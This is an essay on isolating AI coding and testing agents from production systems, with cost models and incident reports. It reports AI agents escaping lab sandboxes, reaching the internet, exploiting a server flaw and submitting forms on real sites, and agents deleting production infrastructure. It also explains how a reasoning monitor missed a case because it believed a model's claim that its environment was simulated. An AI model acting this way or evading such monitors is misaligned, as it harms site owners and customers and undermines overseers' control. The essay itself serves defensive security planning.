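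Such a list covers only the openings its author thought of. Anthropic therefore also asks partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. People should watch the attempt closely, the environment should have no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox should surround the first. If the model finds a way out, it should stop and report it. This could catch flaws the list misses, but it relies on the model to try hard and report honestly.

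A check also covers only the moment it runs. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for an engineer to change a setting or for an agent to open a new outbound route, as OpenAI's agents did with load balancers. A company can repeat the check during the run, but it will also want to monitor the agent.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused outside security tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, while it added more layers. One is a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal security tests to stronger sandboxes.

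According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. That could cut short a 10-hour run, but it's too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the new live classifiers reliably caught the behaviour. A different set of monitors, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's statements that the environment was simulated as true. A network rule is therefore worth keeping even where monitoring is excellent, because a firewall applies the rule regardless of the agent's reasoning.

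Under the August practices, prompts should also specify which systems are in scope and give boundaries as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open. In that case, "You do not have internet access" would be false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

These practices were for security tests, where Anthropic considered such behaviour most likely. On 9 October it described problems elsewhere in its evaluations and internal use. Claude had got around access restrictions, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the affected sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic rated these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Even so, it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026,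 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The suspension covers only evaluations, so Anthropic's staff presumably still use Claude with web access in their daily work.

### Realism and impossible tasks

Evaluators object, with good reason, that sealed environments can make a test misleading. A real attacker has the internet, so a model without it may look less capable than it is. Models may also behave differently when they think their environment isn't real. Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because the environment was in fact simulated, Anthropic is unsure how much the result reveals about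 how they would behave in the real world.

Sealing an environment can provoke the behaviour it is meant to contain. Anthropic warns that agents look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task has no solution. In two of its three July incidents, Claude went looking on the internet after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. Operators who close the connection therefore have to put the necessary tools inside the environment and confirm that the task is still solvable. Anthropic now asks its partners to check this, and AISI is adding similar checks.

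However, the objection does not excuse the Anthropic incidents, because those tests were supposed to have no internet access and the open connection served no purpose. Most of Anthropic's security tests are designed to run without internet access, and the company still uses them to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Neither Anthropic nor AISI has ruled out internet access for tests that need it. Anthropic will consider exceptions for unreleased models if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI admits it once judged the risk acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer network controls, which it hopes will keep tests realistic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*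 that OpenAI also promised to strengthen shared practices for high-risk tests. Finer controls are a sensible compromise, but they share the weakness of allowlists, because the sites that make a test realistic are also places where an agent can affect real people.

A company with a coding agent has an easier choice. It isn't trying to measure the most the agent could do, and it knows roughly which packages and manuals the work requires, so it can supply them from inside the environment and accept some delays. But an agent that compares suppliers' current prices or books travel needs live access to at least some sites, and keeping the agent in a separate account won't protect the people who run those sites.

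## Whether separation is worth its cost

Design B costs more than design A in fees, staff time and delay. A company with good network rules and narrow permissions could reasonably ask what the extra money buys. The case for paying rests on four premises:

1. An agent's environment will fail at some point, so the company has to plan for failure.
2. Inside one environment, common permissions let a single failure spread to production.
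3. Separation requires more mistakes before harm follows.
4. A company can check a few connections more easily than many rules.

### Objections to the premises

There is some evidence that agents' environments fail. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. However, Cyera sells AI security products. A sceptic could also argue that 188 is tiny compared with the number of jobs agents have done, so a company using agents should spend its money on making failures rarer.

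Whether separation is worth its cost depends on how many jobs the company runs. If one job in 100,000 goes badly wrong, to use invented numbers, a company that runs 50,000 jobs a year has a 39% chance of at least one bad failure that year, while a person who runs 500 has a 0.5% chance. Heavy users should plan for failure, but a light user may have better things to spend money on.

Common permissions are a default that a careful company can change. In design A, an engineer can limit the agent's role to named test resources and cap it with a permissions boundary. This works as long as nobody makes a mistake, but the earlier count of policy mistakes showed how many would each be enough to expose the customer records. These limits also cover only cloud permissions. Two projects can share a tool or a file that has the same effect as common permissions, as the Grigorev case below shows.

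A more practical objection to the claim that separation requires more mistakes is that staff copy credentials across to save time. An engineer whose test fails for lack of a database can paste production's address and password into the agent's settings file, defeating in one action a boundary that took weeks to build. Prisma, which makes a database tool, describes an agent that dropped 87 tables after a request about a single field, because the settings file pointed at production and the tool did not check. Prisma is promoting its newer safeguards, but the story reflects badly on its own product. A Russian news story, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), describes a similar case in which an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database that it took for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data.

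Design B still offers some protection here, because the agent can't use a copied database password if its network has no route to the database. But a copied management credential works from almost anywhere, as does a password for a hosted database that accepts connections from the whole internet, so these are the credentials a company most needs to keep out of the agent's environment.

More environments also mean more configuration to get wrong, which is the main objection to the claim about checking. AWS's guidance on isolating workloads describes a management account, a log archive, a security account and further accounts for networks, operations and shared services. A company that wanted one boundary could end up running half a dozen extra accounts. Each would need the same basic controls, and the company would need a way to apply them.

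However, most mistakes in the agent's account expose only that account. The risk to production comes from the few things that cross between the two, and a company can check the network part cheaply. AWS's networking price list, *Amazon VPC*, gives a price of $0.10 for one test of whether a path exists between two points. Checking the route from the agent to the database every day would cost $36.50 a year.

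The same tool works in design A, so separation doesn't make this check easier. But the result should change less often in design B, because someone has to change the link between the two networks to open a path to the agent, whereas any edit to production's network might open one in design A. In both designs, the check misses copied credentials and indirect paths through a shared service.

### Two barriers and a common cause

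Some invented numbers illustrate the objection about copied credentials. Suppose each of two barriers has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%, so adding the second barrier cuts the risk by 95%.

Now add a 2% chance of a common cause that defeats both barriers at once, such as a production administrator's credential in the agent's files. If *c* is the chance of the common cause and *p* is each barrier's own chance of failing, the chance that nothing stops the agent is

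*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*² = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0224,

or about 2.2%. That is nine times the independent figure, and almost all of it comes from the common cause.

A single barrier with the same common cause would fail 6.9% of the time (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05). The second barrier still removes about two-thirds of that risk, compared with 95% if the barriers failed independently. The table shows what further spending would achieve.

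| Improvement | Chance that nothing stops the agent |
|---|---|
| none | 2.2% |
| halve each barrier's own failure rate, to 2.5% | 2.1% |
| add a third barrier that also fails 5% of the time | 2.0% |
| halve the chance of the common cause, to 1% | 1.2% |

A company that already has two reasonable barriers should therefore look for anything that could defeat both before it adds a third. Earlier sections described several possibilities, including an administrator role that exists in every account.

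Separation can backfire. If working across two environments were so awkward that staff copied credentials more often, the chance of a single cause defeating both barriers might rise from 2% to 7%. The two barriers would then fail about 7.2% of the time, slightly more often than the single barrier. This calculation doesn't prove anything about real companies, but it suggests that a boundary people can work with is safer than a stricter one they keep bypassing.

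### What separation costs

An AWS account is free, but the company pays for the resources it uses there. The table shows the cost of a small version of design B for a 730-hour month, based on the cluster fee in AWS's *Amazon EKS FAQs* and AWS's published network prices for its Ohio region. It leaves out the machines that run the agent, which the company needs in either design. The NAT gateway lets machines with only private addresses open connections to the internet.

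| Item | Price | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes cluster | $0.10 an hour | $73.00 |
| NAT gateway in one zone | $0.045 an hour | $32.85 |
| Public address for the gateway | $0.005 an hour | $3.65 |
| 100 GB of downloads through the gateway | $0.045 per GB | $4.50 |
| Peering link to the tools network | no hourly charge | $0.00 |
| **Total** | | **$114.00** |

Some choices raise this bill. A gateway that covers three zones, which are separate groups of data centres in one region, costs three times as much per hour as one that covers a single zone. AWS charges $0.05 an hour for each network attached to a transit hub, so joining two networks that way costs $73 a month before traffic charges. Peering has no hourly fee, though traffic between zones costs $0.01 per GB in each direction.

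A separate cluster also costs more if nobody upgrades it. According to AWS's *Amazon EKS pricing*, each Kubernetes version gets 14 months of standard support after its release on the service, and the hourly fee is then six times as high for the next 12 months. At the $0.60 an hour listed in AWS's *Amazon EKS extended support for Kubernetes versions pricing*, the higher fee comes to $438 a month per cluster. An agent's cluster is likely to fall behind on upgrades, since no customer complains when it does.

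On the other hand, a sealed environment needs no NAT gateway, so the safer version of design B can be cheaper. It does need private endpoints, which have their own hourly charges. A team that doesn't use Kubernetes can also leave out the cluster, which is the largest item in the table.

Prices can push companies towards sharing infrastructure. AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Pricing*, the price list for its Chinese regions, notes beside the hourly fee that one cluster can run several applications using namespaces and access policies. Sharing a cluster is sensible for applications that trust one another, but a coding agent may not be one of them.

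Duplicating services adds maintenance work as well as infrastructure charges. A second package store, login service and test pipeline each need machines, updates and someone to monitor them. Two clusters also waste more capacity than one, because production's pods can't use spare capacity on the agent's machines. AWS can run some of these services for a customer, including Argo CD, a tool that deploys applications to one or more clusters. Using one Argo CD installation for both clusters saves work, but it adds another service that they share.

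Staff time is probably the largest cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that design B takes 40 hours to set up and 5 hours a month to maintain, at $100 an hour. The company would pay staff $4,000 for setup and $6,000 a year for maintenance, compared with $1,368 a year in fees.

In the earlier calculation, the second barrier lowered the yearly risk from 6.9% to 2.2%. Design B costs $7,368 a year after the first year, so by a rough estimate it breaks even if a failure would cost the company about $160,000. A company with thousands of customers could easily lose more. For a hobby project, a separate account on this scale would be a waste of money. But many companies already have a non-production account and people to look after it, so putting the agent there would cost them almost nothing extra.

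The money lost to delays is harder to estimate. An agent may wait for someone to import a package, and an engineer may wait for permission to compare a test result with production. Long waits also give staff a reason to copy credentials, so paying for a quick import process improves security as well as productivity.

### The deletion of Alexey Grigorev's database

On 26 February 2026, a coding agent deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written as alexeyondata, and later in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

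Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from written descriptions. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list. Grigorev wanted to use Claude Code to help move the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He added the new site to the Terraform project and virtual network that already served the course platform.

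Claude Code advised keeping the two apart. Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

The deletion followed from several steps, each of which seemed reasonable at the time:

1. Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. With no list of existing resources, Terraform planned to create about a hundred, when the new site needed five or six.
2. The agent was running without permission checks and had begun creating them before Grigorev stopped it.
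3. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file across in an archive.
4. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent suggested that "destroy" would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one at a time, and Grigorev let it run.

The command deleted the network, the cluster, the load balancers and the database. The database held two and a half years of student submissions, and one of its tables had 1,943,200 rows. The automated backups disappeared too. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in the account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

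Sharing infrastructure to save money did play a part, but through the shared Terraform project, not the shared network. If the new site had its own Terraform project, an empty state file would have been correct, because none of the site's resources existed yet. Terraform would have planned to create five or six resources, and Grigorev would have had no duplicates to remove and no reason to fetch the old state file. A separate Terraform project can use an existing network without managing it, so Grigorev could probably have avoided the disaster while still saving the money.

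*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the deletion to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake started the chain of events, but it could affect the course platform only because both sites were in one Terraform project. Grigorev mainly blames over-reliance on the agent and doesn't fault Claude for running a command he had allowed.

A separate account might also have prevented the loss. If the agent had held credentials only for the new account, its "destroy" command would have failed against production even with the wrong state file. But Grigorev was the only administrator of both projects, so the laptop might well have held production credentials anyway.

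The saving was not worth it. To get technical help, Grigorev had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to the AWS bill. If that bill was more than $100 a month, the support plan alone cost more than sharing could have saved.

Afterwards, Grigorev moved the new site to its own Terraform project, turned on deletion protection and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Each night, about an hour after AWS makes the automated backup, one program now restores the backup into a new database and another queries that database to confirm that it works. Grigorev considered a separate account but decided against it. In the interview, he said he would certainly use separate accounts if he had a team for each service, but the extra work was not worthwhile for one person. That seems a fair judgement, since the easiest change, a second Terraform project, removed the link that caused the deletion.

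### Realistic data without the customers

A script also turns Grigorev's backups into a database on his own computer, where he can experiment with real student submissions. Many developers do the same, because realistic tests need realistic data. For example, an agent may be unable to reproduce a fault that affects only customers with apostrophes in their names if no test customer has such a name.

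A copy of production data is as sensitive as the original. If a company puts an unaltered copy of its customer database in the agent's account, the agent cannot delete the original, but it can read and leak every record. The copy may also be less secure than the original, since people tend to protect test systems less carefully.

**Masking** replaces sensitive values before the data leaves production. For example, it might replace each email address with a code calculated from the address and a secret key. The same address always produces the same code, so the agent can still match a customer's bookings to the right payments. The key must stay in production. Without a key, anyone could compute the code for every possible value and look for matches. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, which a computer can work through quickly.

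Masking names and numbers doesn't make records anonymous. Suppose a company has a million customers and leaves their birth dates and postal areas unmasked. Birth dates spanning 80 years and 1,000 postal areas make about 29 million combinations. If customers were spread evenly, about 97% of them would have a combination that nobody else shared, so someone who knew a customer's birth date and address could find their record. Real customers cluster in some areas and age groups, but a large share would probably still be unique. Free-text notes can also identify customers, because staff write names and phone numbers in them.

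The company should run the masking program in the production account and copy only the masked data to the agent's environment. If it copies the data first and masks it there, the real records stay in that environment until the masking finishes, and a backup may keep them for much longer.

**Synthetic data** avoids most of this. The company writes a program that generates invented customers with plausible names, dates and bookings. The program needs only the structure of the database, so a coding agent can write it without seeing any real records. But the invented data includes only the oddities somebody thought of. To capture more of them, the company can train a statistical model on the real records, but the model may reproduce some of those records, so the company has to check its output.

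**Database branches** are copies that some database services offer. A new branch shares the original's stored data, and the service stores only later changes to the branch. An agent can therefore copy a large database within seconds, try a risky change and discard the branch. Data it deletes from the branch remains in the original.

Database branches protect production data from damage, but they don't hide it, because a full branch of the customer database contains every customer's records. An agent with a password for one branch can do little harm to the original database, but an agent with a key that can create and delete branches may also be able to delete the original.

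The methods work well together. A company can produce one masked copy each night in the agent's account and give every job its own branch of that copy. For a coding agent, synthetic data is the better starting point, and the company can use masked data for faults that the synthetic data doesn't reproduce.

### Agents whose job is in production

Some agents have to work on live systems and could not do their job in a separate account. Amazon's experience with its own agents is an example.

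In December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change AWS Cost Explorer, a live system that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which relies on four people familiar with the matter, reports that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted the system for 13 hours. According to the newspaper, employees said that such tools had the same permissions as the person using them and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

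Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

The two accounts agree on what matters for isolation, which is that the agent had more access than it should have had. Amazon's remedy was to require a second person's approval. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the system by hand. But comparing Kiro with any other tool understates the agent's part in the incident, because Kiro reportedly chose deletion as the solution instead of just running a command it was given, as an ordinary tool would.

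The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about whether there was another incident. The Financial Times reported a second disruption, involving a different AI tool, and quoted Amazon as saying that it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon later wrote in a post that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false. GeekWire noted the tension between the two statements. There may have been a disruption to an internal system that Amazon doesn't count as AWS, but neither source establishes this.

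*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the March 2026 outages on Amazon's shopping site and reports four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to Amazon, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and in that one an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. No boundary around the tool would have prevented this, because the engineer who acted on its advice had legitimate access to production.

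A limit on how much one change can affect could have helped, which fits Amazon's explanation of the incident. Roytburg cites an internal note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. Both the note and the denial could be true if the friction applies to every change, whether or not AI was used to write it.

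### Read-only copies, reviewed changes and temporary permissions

An agent that investigates faults can often work from a read-only copy. Many databases can maintain a replica, a second database that continuously copies changes from the main one and accepts no others. The agent can run slow queries on the replica without affecting customers, and no query it sends there can delete a record from the original. The replica contains real customer data, so the agent's outbound access needs to be tightly restricted. The agent's login should also work only on the replica, since an agent with a management credential could still delete both databases.

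A read-only copy would have let Kiro diagnose the problem with Cost Explorer, but not fix it. An agent that makes changes can instead send them through a reviewed pipeline. With Terraform, this works in four steps:

1. The agent writes the proposed change but holds no production credential.
2. The pipeline asks Terraform for a plan, which lists every resource that the change would create, alter or delete, and saves it.
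3. A person reads the plan, and the pipeline automatically rejects any plan that deletes a database.
4. The pipeline applies exactly the saved plan. If the state has changed in the meantime, Terraform refuses to run it.

This would probably have saved Grigorev's database. The plan would have listed the database among the deletions, and the automatic rule would have stopped the change even if Grigorev had approved it without reading the plan. The rule matters because reviewers grow careless. It is better to ask people to review only changes that could do serious harm. Grigorev mentioned Atlantis, a tool that runs Terraform in this way, but considered it overkill for someone who would be approving his own requests.

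A pipeline is often too slow in an emergency, and some repairs require an agent to try something and watch the result. Temporary permissions suit this work better. The agent normally has no write access to production. When it needs write access, a person grants it a role for a limited time, as short as 15 minutes on AWS. The person can also narrow the role's permissions further for that session.

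If an agent needs write access for one hour a month, a permanent credential would be usable for all 8,760 hours of the year, while temporary ones would be usable for 12, or about 0.14% of the time. Temporary credentials greatly reduce the chance that the agent uses its access during an unrelated task, as happened at PocketOS. They do little to prevent mistakes in the approved task itself. Kiro's engineers wanted it to change the live system and would presumably have given it temporary access. To prevent the deletion, they would have had to let Kiro change the system's settings but not delete the system.

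For routine changes, a reviewed pipeline is the best of these options because it shows a person the consequences before they happen. Temporary permissions are a reasonable exception for urgent repairs, if they limit what the agent can do as well as how long it has access. The table covers other kinds of work using the same reasoning.

| Kind of work | Suitable boundary | Data and access |
|---|---|---|
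| One person's small project | same account, but separate Terraform projects and credentials | an independent backup that the agent can't delete |
| Writing and testing code for a team | separate account and virtual network | synthetic or masked data; imported packages |
| Testing Kubernetes software | separate cluster in the agents' account | no production credentials on the machines |
| Running untrusted code for many users | sandboxes in their own cluster and account | no outbound access by default |
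| Testing whether a model can attack systems | dedicated infrastructure with no route out | a connection check before each run |
| Analysing customer records | separate account with a read-only or masked copy | outbound access only to the model |
| Investigating live faults | a read-only role in production | logs and a replica of the database |
| Routine changes to production | agent outside production, with a reviewed pipeline | no production credential |
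| Urgent repairs | a temporary role in production | named actions only; no deletions |
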